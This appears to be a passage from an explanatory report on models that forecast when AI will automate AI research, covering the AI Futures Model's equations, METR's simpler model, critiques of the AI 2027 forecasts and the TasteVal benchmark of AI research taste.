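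Training AI to imitate researchers could also fail to teach it the hardest part of research judgement. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI's proposals with papers that researchers published later. It found that AI struggled mainly to turn the directions a field would take into the concrete approaches the field went on to pursue, and less to find the directions themselves. The results of AI's own experiments would be a better training signal. Companies can already collect these cheaply for small experiments, so taste in designing such experiments is probably trainable. There is much weaker evidence that companies can train AI to choose problems well.

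### Telling a temporary limit from a permanent one

Experts disagree about which of these arguments will matter most, and CSET found that workshop participants often talked past each other because they pictured research differently. In one picture, AI automates more and more tasks, and faster progress soon overcomes any that are hard to automate. In another, AI automates nearly everything, but progress still levels off because ideas get harder to find. Others expect AI to remain unable to do certain tasks, such as setting up whole new research programmes, so people would limit the pace.

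CSET describes an "expanding pie" scenario in which, whenever AI takes over some tasks, researchers discover that further progress needs something else only people can do. Human judgement might then remain a bottleneck even if AI mastered every kind of judgement researchers use today, although progress could still be very fast.

The same evidence can fit several of these views. If AI automates more tasks, people who expect rapid progress see the start of an acceleration, while sceptics reply that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. Sceptics see a lasting weakness when AI fails at something, but the others expect better tools to fix it. CSET concludes that new data may not settle the dispute in advance.

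More specific data could still help, because the three limits would have different effects inside a company. If people's time is the limit, finished experiments will pile up waiting for decisions. If the quality of AI's choices is the limit, projects chosen by AI will produce less than projects chosen by people and given the same compute. If trust is the limit, people will approve nearly everything AI proposes, and their few changes won't improve the results.

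CSET suggests tracking how much compute companies devote to experiments designed mainly by AI. This would show how far managers trust AI's research taste, but they might trust it too much or too little. A fairer test would give equal compute to projects chosen by AI and by people, not tell the teams which were which, and compare the results months later. If the gap between AI's projects and people's narrowed with each new model, the limit would look temporary. The best evidence of a lasting limit would be a gap that stayed the same over several generations of models, despite companies' efforts to train taste.

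Researchers could also record which tasks still need a person. A shrinking list would point towards full automation, while a list that kept gaining new tasks as old ones were automated would support the expanding pie. CSET ranks research tasks from engineering, through running experiments and proposing ideas, up to strategy and leadership. It warns that little evidence of progress on the highest tasks may appear until shortly before full automation, so a long period without visible progress on them would be harder to interpret.

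## The AI Futures Model, stage by stage

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, combines all of these parts in one simulation of the leading AI company. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in it. Measurements support some of them and the rest are guesses, so the developers Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead each run the model with their own values.

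### One turn of the loop

The model takes forecasts of the company's human workforce and compute as external inputs. Fixed shares of the compute go to training, experiments and running AI coders. The model calculates everything else in a loop that starts with effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency (S).

In the model, the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve in the logarithm of effective compute. By default the curve levels off at 105%, so AI can do all coding tasks at a finite level of effective compute. METR calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary. AI also keeps getting more efficient at tasks it can already do.

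Next, the model adds up the labour on each coding task i:

G_i = H_i + η_i × K_i

H is human labour, K is the compute that runs AI coders, and η is how much work AI gets out of each unit of compute (zero for tasks it can't do yet). The model divides people and compute among the tasks as productively as it can, then combines the tasks with a CES function:

coding labour = (average of G_i^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

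The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The default ρ of −2 gives the σ of 1/3 mentioned earlier.

This counts coders working in parallel. Raising it to the power λ, which is near 0.5, gives serial coding labour, L. A second CES function combines L with experiment compute, E, to give experiment throughput, X, the rate at which the company gets useful experiments done:

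X = [α × L^ρ + (1 − α) × (E^0.65)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This time ρ is about −0.155, or σ = 0.87, which makes labour and compute slight complements. Because σ is below 1, fixed compute caps how much coding labour can speed up research, though the developers are very unsure how high the cap is. Their 90% range for research speed with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times the normal rate. If the cap is about 20 times, the middle of that range on a log scale, α is 0.37 and doubling serial coding labour raises throughput only 1.3-fold.

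Two more equations complete the loop:

research effort = T × X

S′ = S^(1−β) × research effort

T is the company's research taste, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The higher S then raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

β is the inverse of r, the returns to research effort. The December median for β was about 0.315, which makes r about 3.2. That looks optimistic beside Ho and Whitfill's 1.2 to 1.9, but they measured research effort by counting papers. This model takes the square root of coding labour and discounts extra chips, so its measure of effort grows more slowly, and the same record of progress implies a higher r.

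### Where taste enters

The model multiplies throughput, the output of the CES function, by taste, so doubling taste doubles research effort however scarce chips are. Taste has a smaller effect if it multiplies experiment compute instead, as in Jaffe and Sherburn's approach. Doubling it would then speed up algorithmic progress only 1.4-fold in a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights.

*Pseudocode for the model*, which describes an older prototype, defines taste more literally. A research team with taste T picks T experiments at random from a pool of 10,000 and runs the one with the largest expected efficiency gain relative to the working time it needs. Doubling T doesn't double the value of the chosen experiment. If the experiments' values were normally distributed, the best of four would average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of eight 1.42.

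In the December model, the median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. AI's taste rises on the same scale by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles. When AI's taste exceeds that of some researchers, its judgement replaces theirs, and the company's taste is the average after these replacements. The table shows the effect on research effort.

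| AI's taste compared with the company's researchers | AI's taste (T) | Company's average taste, relative to having no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below the median | 0.66 | 1.02 times |
| Equal to the median | 1 | 1.12 times |
| 1 standard deviation above | 1.5 | 1.5 times |
| 2 standard deviations above | 2.3 | 2.1 times |
| 3.1 standard deviations above | 3.7 | 3.4 times |

AI that is as good as the typical researcher therefore adds little, and most of the gain comes as AI overtakes the best people. This result depends on taking a simple average of researchers' taste. Kwa objected that the few best researchers probably matter more than an average implies, because they set the direction for everyone else. If so, a company already gets most of the benefit of its best people's taste, and AI has less to add before it overtakes them. The developers accept that another way of combining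 people's taste might be better.

Nobody had measured how quickly AI climbs this scale when the model came out, so the developers estimated it from how fast AI had passed through the human range on other metrics. Lifland's December median was a gain of about 0.4 standard deviations per doubling of effective compute. The evidence for the scale's spacing is also thin. A survey with 12 respondents suggested that each standard deviation is worth about the same in the upper part of the human range as across the whole upper half. The formula also implies that, before the model's limits on taste take effect, AI nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas 50 times as good, and the survey can't show whether that is true. Jaffe and Sherburn have since tried to replace some of these guesses with measurements.

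When the AI Futures Model came out, one reader raised a more basic objection, that researchers learn taste from experiments and that this taste goes out of date as the field moves into unfamiliar territory. The model instead makes AI's taste depend on effective compute alone. If the objection is right, AI that has read everything people know about research would start with good taste but need a steady supply of new experiments to keep it, so limits on chips would matter more than they do in the model.

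### Three stages and one run

The developers divide a run into three stages, although the same equations apply throughout. In the first stage, AI automates coding. This stage ends at Automated Coder (AC), defined in the simulation as AI that could match the output of the company's whole coding staff working without AI, while using no more than 5% of the company's compute. In the second stage, AI's research taste catches up with the best researcher's, which is the model's version of Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The third stage runs from SAR through TED-AI to superintelligence, which the model defines as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice as far above the best people as they are above the median professional.

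The table shows a simplified run. The developers supplied the coding level for December 2025 and the coding and taste levels for May 2030. The May 2030 levels come from a run with Kokotajlo's December settings. The other figures come from the equations, using Lifland's December medians for taste, a ceiling of 20 on the benefit of coding, and constant experiment compute. The last two rows keep coding at its May 2030 speed to isolate the effect of taste.

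| Point in the run | Serial coding uplift | Experiment throughput | AI's taste | Average taste | Research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1.3 | 1.1 | Too low to matter | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| May 2030 | 10 | 2.1 | Median researcher | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Effective compute 10 times higher | 10 | 2.1 | 91st percentile | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Effective compute about 200 times higher | 10 | 2.1 | Best researcher (SAR) | 3.4 | 7.3 |

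The first row agrees with Lifland's own figure of 1.1 for AI's speed-up of software research at the time. By May 2030 coding is ten times as fast, but throughput only doubles because compute is limited. Another tenfold speed-up in coding would multiply research effort by only 1.8, whereas the improvement in taste up to SAR triples it.

Whether progress speeds up during that climb depends on where the 200-fold increase in effective compute comes from. If better algorithms supply all of it, ideas become harder to find, and the same rate of progress takes 5.3 times as much research effort (200^0.315). Effort has only tripled, so algorithms improve at less than 60% of their May 2030 pace. New chips raise AI's research taste without making ideas harder to find, so if algorithms and bigger training runs each contribute a 14-fold increase, the required effort rises only 2.3-fold and progress is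 about 1.3 times as fast as in May 2030.

### The taste-only singularity

The developers wanted to know whether taste could keep progress accelerating by itself after full automation, with no new chips and no further improvement in coding. They call this a taste-only singularity. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. With training compute fixed, taste is proportional to S^m, and the last equation of the loop becomes

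S′/S ∝ S^(m − β)

The growth rate rises with S if m is greater than β, that is, if AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of taste then takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before.

The December medians were 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β. With those values, each doubling would take about 20% longer than the last, so there would be no taste-only singularity. The simulations with Lifland's parameters drew values from the whole range he considers plausible. A taste-only singularity occurred in 38% of them, and in 17% each doubling took less than 0.7 times as long as the last.

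In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported new values for taste, partly in response to a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. Lifland raised both the slope, which sets how fast AI's taste improves, and the advantage of top researchers over median ones. Halstead published values for the first time, and Kokotajlo kept existing ones. The last two columns of the table show the formula's results with those values, keeping β and everything else at the December medians.

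| Developer | Taste slope | Top researcher's taste (median = 1) | m | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 1.07 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.89 |

On these figures, Lifland's median case falls short of the threshold, while Halstead's and Kokotajlo's pass it. The difference comes from modest disagreements about quantities that all three had to judge with little data. Progress can also be fast without a taste-only singularity, because in the full model labs keep adding chips and coding keeps improving. Many of the December runs without one still reached superintelligence quickly.

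### How the model dates the Automated Coder

The loop describes how effective compute grows, but the level at which coding is fully automated has to be estimated separately. The developers originally estimated it from METR's time horizons, the lengths of tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability. They matched past horizons to effective compute, extended the relationship to the horizon they thought AC would need, and set the automation curve to reach 100% at the corresponding level of effective compute.

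Lifland's median requirement was a horizon of 125 working years. If AI can now do tasks that take a person an hour, that is about 18 doublings away. At 5.5 months per doubling, Lifland's estimate of the pace in December, reaching it would take a little over eight years. If each doubling is 10% quicker than the last, it would take less than four years, and if each is 5% slower, nearly 13. The AI Futures Model applies this adjustment to effective compute instead of calendar time, so a later slowdown in chip supply makes the long cases even longer. METR found that changing this parameter alone could move AC from 2028 to 2049.

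The developers argue that doublings of AI's time horizon should get quicker. They reason that AI will one day outperform people at coding tasks of any length, which would make its horizon infinite, and an exponential trend never reaches infinity. A reader replied on the AI Futures Project's blog that even a superintelligence is a finite system, so its horizon might grow from 100 years to 10,000 but would always be finite. The group agreed that exponential trends are much more common in general but still held that these doublings should get quicker.

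Much of this dispute depends on how a horizon is defined. If it is the longest task for which a company should choose AI over a person, the developers are right that no finite horizon describes AI that is always the better choice. But that property of the scale doesn't determine how much more effective compute AI needs before it can replace a coding staff, which is the quantity the model requires. With Kokotajlo's December settings, switching to an exponential trend moved AC from 2029 to 2034, although using the faster four-month doubling time of recent models brought it back to 2030.

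In August 2026 the group added two other ways of finding the level, and it now combines all three. The one it trusts most extrapolates coding uplift. Lifland and colleagues explain this method with a simple version that assumes uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one leaves only AI's contribution, since an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. They describe uplift as a speed-up for engineers, so it is a serial speed-up.

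Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today and 20 at AC, with uplift minus one doubling every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028. The other rows of the table change one number at a time.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of uplift minus one | Uplift at AC | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
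| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | March 2030 |

The 32 comes from the median run of the full model, the 4 from Anthropic's staff survey, and the 1.04 from Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, which is based on a METR study. These assumptions differ widely but move the date by less than three years, compared with 21 years for the time-horizon parameter. However, the numbers all need to measure the same kind of uplift. In the December model, AI's help was equivalent to having 1.8 times as many engineers, a parallel uplift that corresponds to a serial uplift of only 1.3. If the 32 were also parallel, its serial equivalent would be 5.7, and the same extrapolation would reach it in July 2027.

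The doubling time is the weakest of the three inputs. According to Lifland and colleagues, surveys at Anthropic showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. They lengthen this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the second figure, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. They also argue that exaggeration by staff would distort the trend only if it had increased. But the first figure is a median among 30 especially heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so part of the rise could come from the change in method. Kokotajlo settled on five months partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought uplift was growing more slowly.

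The full model uses the same information less directly. Three things determine its automation curve: today's uplift, how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, and the capability level at which AI can do them all. A time horizon or revenue target sets that level independently of the curve. With the uplift method, the developers enter how fast uplift is growing now, and the model derives the level from the curve's shape. Growth in uplift also speeds up near the end because the automation curve passes 100%.

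The third method uses revenue. So far, each 15-point rise in ECI scores has accompanied a tenfold rise in the leading AI company's annual revenue. The group extends that relationship to the revenue it would expect a company to have when it has just reached AC. This figure is hard to guess, but if revenue grows five- to sevenfold a year, as the developers expect, a guess that is ten times too high delays the forecast arrival of AC by only 14 to 17 months. The more serious problem is that revenue can rise for reasons unrelated to capability, such as a company using more of its chips to serve customers.

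All three methods gave similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident in them. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had supplied the inputs. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing uplift parameters. The developers' medians for AC in August still ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. Four months earlier, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

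### The AI 2027 models

The group's earlier models accompanied *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their research within about two years. The models' main milestone was the superhuman coder, a more demanding version of AC. It had to be as productive as a company whose coders were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies each.

One model forecast when this would arrive, mainly by extrapolating time horizons. A second model forecast the "takeoff" from there to superintelligence. For each pair of milestones, the developers estimated how long people alone would need to get from one to the next, and how much AI at each milestone would multiply the pace of progress. The simulation raised the multiplier gradually between the two. For example, if people would need five years, and the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 by the same percentage for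 each equal step of progress, the gap takes about six months.

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. Its most damaging point concerned the 40–45% of runs in which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. In those runs, all the doublings together take no more than ten times as long as the first. If the first takes four and a half months, AI reaches an infinite horizon in under four years, almost regardless of whether its starting horizon is one minute or one day. Those runs largely determined the median, so the model's headline date depended much less on current AI abilities than readers would have expected.

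titotal also objected that the runs labelled "exponential" still grew faster than exponentially, because AI was speeding up research in them too. In another version of the model, the developers had forecast scores on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, by fitting a curve and then adjusting the result for other factors. They hadn't made this clear.

Lifland agreed that both points needed clarifying, said it was plausible that RE-Bench didn't belong in the model at all, and awarded titotal $500 under the group's scheme for rewarding people who find errors. titotal still thought the model too complicated, while Lifland thought it important to make a best guess about every relevant factor. The group followed Lifland's approach in the December rebuild. The new model is more elaborate and still includes doublings that get quicker, although users can now change that setting and see how much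 it matters.

With median parameters, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if horizon doublings got quicker and in September 2028 if they didn't. The rebuilt model put it in December 2031, three to five years later. The developers break down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
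| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute now limits progress | 1 year |

The two-year item corrects a mistake about diminishing returns. In the old model, AI that doubled the speed of research permanently doubled the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which ignored the fact that ideas get harder to find. The old model also overestimated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder milestone, partly because of a bug in how it interpolated the multiplier between the present and that milestone. The developers say that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. They deserve credit for saying so, but it also shows how far the forecast date could move without any unexpected change in AI progress.

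The rebuild also made the forecast takeoff slower. In the old model, r was 2.77 or 1.56, depending on the stage, so each doubling of AI's research speed-up took between 0.64 and 0.78 times as long as the last. The new median r is lower, at 1.2, mostly because of a more cautious estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves.

### Which parameters matter

In the time-horizon version, the date of AC depends most on whether horizon doublings get quicker, then on the current doubling time and the horizon that AC requires. Research taste hardly matters at this stage, because AI's taste isn't yet good enough to raise the company's average.

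After AC, the most important parameter is the slope of AI's taste. Several others can stretch the time from AC to superintelligence beyond six and a half years when set to pessimistic values:

- how good AI's taste already is at AC
- how much better top researchers are than median ones
- how fast algorithms were improving in 2024
- how much research slows down with a tenth of the experiment compute
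- how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour
- how far beyond SAR AI has to get before it counts as TED-AI

The parameters for the first stage also affect the third, though less directly. Kwa noticed that removing the speed-up in horizon doublings lengthened the time from AC to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four. The developers suspected that this was only because AC came later, when they expect chip supplies to be growing more slowly. They tested this by delaying AC in two ways. Making the doublings speed up less put AC in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. Starting with a longer doubling time put them in December 2039 and February 2044. As they had predicted, the gap was the same in both cases, at four years and two months. Later automation therefore tends to be followed by slower progress in this model. Kokotajlo doubts that this is realistic,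 because a company that automates research late would have accumulated far more chips by then.

With Lifland's December parameters, the median simulation took five years to get from AC to superintelligence. In August the AI Futures Project changed the model to simulate training runs explicitly. A better algorithm used to improve the company's AI at once, but now the company has to train a new AI first, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. However, the model doesn't let AI speed up the design and manufacture of chips, an important omission that makes the simulated takeoffs slower. Halstead thinks that including this effect would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely.

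## A simpler model without research taste or full automation

The AI Futures Model's 33 parameters make it hard to tell which results come from its basic structure and which from one or two uncertain guesses. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler version with eight. It doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill or use time horizons, which Kwa suspects are too poorly defined for the purpose. To be cautious, Kwa also assumes that AI never fully automates research, that more of one task can't make up for less of another, and that horizon doublings don't get quicker. If AI still automates nearly all AI R&D by the early 2030s in this model, that forecast doesn't depend on the features behind the larger model's fastest runs.

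### The two equations

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1/(1 + (E_hac/(C × S))^v)

In the first equation, S is algorithmic efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so at f = 0.75, each remaining task gets four times as many people with the same staff. Because these people work in parallel, α includes the discount for parallel work and is lower than the labour exponents in earlier formulas. The first two terms together give research output. The last term accounts for ideas getting harder to find as S rises, as in the AI Futures Model.

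The second equation makes f follow an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × S, increases. AI can do half of the tasks when effective compute reaches E_hac, and v sets how quickly automation spreads from there. METR gives the range for 1/v because effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(1/v), which is between 4.5 and 67, to take f from 50% to 73%.

| Quantity | Meaning | Range | Value in the examples below |
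|---|---|---|---|
| f in January 2026 | Share of tasks AI can do | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Growth of S in January 2026 | Pace of algorithmic progress | 5-fold a year | 5-fold a year |
| α | Returns to labour | about 0.1 to 0.35 | 0.2 |
| ζ | Returns to compute | about 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.7 |
| β | How quickly ideas get harder to find | 0.3 to 1 | 0.65 |
| 1/v | How slowly automation spreads | 1.5 to 4.2 | 2.86 (v = 0.35) |
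| L | Human labour | Doubles each year until 2029, then grows 10% a year | Same |
| C | Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then about twofold, slowing to 1.25-fold by 2058 | Same |

Kwa calls the ranges "basically educated guesses", taken from other forecasting models and from asking around. (The ranges for α and ζ follow from guesses about their sum and labour's share of it.)

### One step by hand

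At f = 0.5, 1/(1 − f) is 2, and research is 2^0.2, or 1.15, times as fast as it would be without AI. At f = 0.99, 1/(1 − f) is 100, and research is 100^0.2, or 2.5, times as fast. If f jumped from 0.5 to 0.99 overnight, with the same staff, chips and algorithms, research would become 2.2 times as fast. Algorithms that had been improving fivefold a year would then improve about 34-fold a year.

But f can't jump, because it depends on effective compute. The second equation implies that

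f/(1 − f) = (C × S/E_hac)^v

The left side rises from 1 at f = 0.5 to 99 at f = 0.99, so effective compute has to grow by a factor of 99^(1/0.35), or about 500,000. At the January 2026 pace, with algorithms improving fivefold a year and compute growing 2.6-fold, that takes about five years. Over those years ideas get harder to find, which offsets much of the gain.

### Why progress can't run away

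Near full automation, 1/(1 − f) is almost equal to (C × S/E_hac)^v. Putting this into the first equation gives

S′/S ∝ L^α × C^(ζ+αv) × S^(αv−β)

Making algorithms 1% more efficient raises research output by αv% through automation, but also makes further progress β% harder. With fixed staff and chips, progress accelerates only if αv is greater than β. This is the general condition for self-sustaining acceleration, written in this model's symbols.

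Within METR's ranges, αv is at most 0.35/1.5, or 0.23, and β is at least 0.3, so no combination of values meets the condition. With the middle values, αv is 0.07 and β is 0.65, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.5 times as long as the last. Even with the most favourable values, each doubling takes 5% longer than the last. The feedback is even weaker at lower levels of automation, because 1% more efficiency raises 1/(1 − f) by only v × f per cent.

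According to METR's note, the logistic curve and the lack of a taste model make "superexponential growth impossible without superexponential growth in inputs". The derivation supports this only in part, because ruling out a runaway also depends on the chosen parameter ranges. If AI workers coordinated so well that α was 0.5, the highest αv would be 0.33, and progress could run away at β = 0.3 even though people still did some of the work.

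Algorithmic progress can also speed up for a while when staff and compute grow at steady exponential rates, because its pace moves towards a fixed rate and may start below it. The table gives the rate near full automation for three values of β.

| β | Compute grows 2.6-fold and staff double each year | Compute doubles and staff grow 10% each year | Neither grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 45-fold a year | 11-fold a year | Progress keeps slowing |
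| 0.65 | 4.5-fold a year | 2.6-fold a year | Progress keeps slowing |
| 1 | 2.6-fold a year | 1.8-fold a year | Progress keeps slowing |

At β = 0.3, algorithmic progress could rise from fivefold a year to a much faster rate, but it would slow down again if the number of chips and staff stopped growing.

### What sets the date

METR draws the parameters at random from their ranges and plots 40 of the resulting runs. In the median run, AI automates 99% of AI R&D in 2032. The note gives the date as late 2032 in its summary and mid-2032 in its list of observations, and Kwa doesn't put much weight on the exact date. By 2035, most runs have 300 to 3,000 times as much research output and algorithms that are at least 1,000 times as efficient.

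Research output measures effort, so 300 times the output doesn't mean that AI improves 300 times as fast. In a run with the middle values above, f reaches 0.99 in early 2032. The table shows what has changed by then.

| Input | Increase since January 2026 | Effect on research output |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | about 150-fold | 34 times |
| Human staff | about 11-fold | 1.6 times |
| AI's parallel uplift | 50-fold (from 2 to 100) | 2.2 times |
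| All three | | about 120 times |

By that time algorithms are about 3,300 times as efficient, so maintaining the original pace would take about 190 times as much research output (3,300^0.65). Research output is only 120 times as high, so algorithms improve 2.7-fold a year instead of fivefold.

Most of the extra output comes from chips. In this run, holding AI's help with research at its January 2026 level would delay f reaching 0.99 by only about seven months. So although the model includes a feedback loop, its forecast date depends mostly on its assumptions about how fast compute grows and how much effective compute it takes to automate the remaining tasks.

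METR's sensitivity analysis is consistent with this. High values of β and 1/v delay the date most, but β = 0.9 still gives 2034, and slow automation alone delays it to 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6. The balance between labour and compute matters little because both grow quickly. In the middle run, labour including AI's uplift grows about 540-fold and compute about 150-fold, so moving 0.1 from ζ to α raises final research output only from about 120 to 136 times its starting level.

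Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. A wall would mean something like growth in compute and staff slowing around 2030, with no new architectures and nothing new worth spending resources on. This conclusion is too confident, because the forecast depends heavily on v, which is hard to estimate. Suppose AI could do 37.5% of research tasks in January 2026, and effective compute had grown 13-fold over the previous year. Then 1/v is 2.9 if AI could do 20% of tasks a year earlier, but 1.5 if it could do only 10%. Few people could say whether 20% or 10% is closer to the truth for early 2025, yet the resulting difference in 1/v covers half of METR's range.

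### How it differs from the larger model

The table compares the main structural choices. The last column gives the effect of choosing the simpler version.

| Choice | Simpler model | AI Futures Model | Effect of the simpler choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Part of the general pool of tasks | A separate skill that multiplies experiment throughput | Slower progress after AI automates coding; the date is too early if taste lags behind other skills |
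| Full automation | AI approaches 100% but never reaches it | The coding curve levels off at 105%, so AI reaches 100% | Later date, slower progress afterwards |
| Substitution between tasks | None (σ = 0) | Slight (σ = 1/3), within coding | Later date, slower progress |
| Speed of automated tasks | They never delay the rest | AI starts out somewhat faster than people and improves | Earlier date, faster progress |
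| Labour and compute | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | CES (σ = 0.87) | Slightly earlier date, faster progress |
| Anchor | Guesses about algorithmic progress and f in January 2026 | Originally time horizons; since August mainly coding uplift | Later than if horizon doublings get much quicker, earlier than if they don't |

With an automation ceiling of 105% and the same v, going from 50% to 99% automation takes a 4,000-fold increase in effective compute instead of 500,000-fold. At the January 2026 pace, that is a little over three years instead of five. The two curves have nearly the same slope at 50%, so we can't determine which is right by measuring how fast automation is spreading now. The comparison isn't exact, because the larger model applies its curve to coding only.

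Substitution between tasks increases the overall speed of research less here than it increases the raw speed-ups. At 90% automation and α = 0.2, the larger model's 32-fold limit makes research as a whole 2.0 times as fast, compared with 1.6 times under Amdahl's law.

Kwa asked Lifland why the larger model doesn't use Cobb-Douglas for labour and compute. Lifland answered that infinite compute would then produce infinite progress, even with the same staff. Kwa doesn't find that so implausible, since a company with infinite compute might reach superintelligence within weeks. Kwa also argues that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the relevant period, which is too little for the choice of formula to matter much. This range depends on the simpler model's other restrictions, though. If AI could do all the coding, as in the larger model, labour could outgrow compute by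 far more.

The assumption that automated tasks never delay the rest makes the forecast date earlier, because it ignores the chips that AI workers need. According to the note, only the change to Cobb-Douglas has this effect, so the simpler model is less cautious than Kwa describes it. Still, leaving out research taste and assuming a permanent human share probably delay the forecast date by more than the other two changes bring it forward.

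### What simplicity gains and loses

The model's main advantage is that anyone can check it with a calculator and see which guesses matter. In the model, nearly complete automation in the early 2030s doesn't require superhuman research taste or ever-faster doublings of time horizons, as long as compute keeps growing and automation keeps spreading at a plausible rate.

The larger model gave similar dates at the time. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Lifland's settings put AC in late 2030, which Lifland adjusted to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. But the two forecasts aren't independent, because Kwa took many of the parameter ranges from other forecasters, and the simpler model's compute series after 2030 approximates the one in the larger model.

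The simpler model also gives a much narrower range of dates. Lifland's adjusted forecast gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085, whereas most runs of METR's model reach 99% automation by the mid-2030s. One of the larger model's developers found this much confidence in a date before 2040 implausible, and Kwa agreed that a forecast taking everything into account should be less certain. Kwa would like to test the model on past data, but this isn't feasible because AI did too little of the research before 2025.

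Without research taste, the model is also of little use for predicting what happens after AI automates most research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* predicts that improvements in taste would be the main cause of any intelligence explosion on fixed hardware, and Kwa accepts that progress could be much faster than the simpler model predicts if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient. Kwa also treats the model as a forecast of AC or SAR, but its equations, taken literally, make SAR impossible. People always do some of the tasks and nothing can substitute for them, so a company that relied on AI alone would produce no research.

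Finally, the inputs are out of date. They include a parallel uplift of 1.33 to 2 in January 2026, while Kwa's central guess in July was a serial uplift of 2.5 at Anthropic. At λ = 0.5, that corresponds to a parallel uplift of about 6 and f = 0.84. If f starts at 0.84 in mid-2026, with v = 0.35 and effective compute still growing 13-fold a year, a simplified calculation has it reaching 0.99 in 2029. The same calculation gives 2031 if f was 0.375 in January.

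The 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress that Lifland and colleagues infer for Anthropic is harder to fit. If algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, AI must have made algorithmic progress about twice as fast. With α = 0.2, that requires a parallel uplift of about 36, so AI would already be doing 97% of the research tasks. That is difficult to reconcile with Anthropic's August figure of 26% for R&D work that AI completes with little supervision. Either the speed-up is smaller than it looks, or AI is also helping with the tasks people still do, or extra labour is worth more than METR assumed. If extra labour is worth more, α and αv are both higher, which would weaken the argument that runaway progress is impossible.

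## How good AI research taste is, as measured

METR's simpler model leaves out research taste. The AI Futures Model includes it, but its developers had to guess how fast AI's taste improves. In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research replaced part of that guess with a measurement. Their test, TasteVal, covers experimental taste but not the choice of problems.

### How TasteVal works

The AI under test acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a second AI, the coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in scores should come from the researcher's choice of experiments. Two AI monitors keep the roles separate. One rejects descriptions so vague that the coder would have to make research decisions, and the other rejects reports in which the coder suggests what to try next.

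Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that future models can't learn the answers. The tasks include choosing pretraining data, pretraining small language models and defending models against hostile prompts. In one unused task, which illustrates the format, the researcher has to select 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about five billion, taken from raw web pages in nine languages. Every language counts equally towards the score, but the pool has 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher has to decide how strictly to filter the Chinese text and how often to repeat the Zulu.

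Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, within a limit of 120 hours overall. Time spent thinking doesn't count toward the 40 hours. After an experiment, the researcher sees a score on one dataset, but the final result comes from a hidden dataset.

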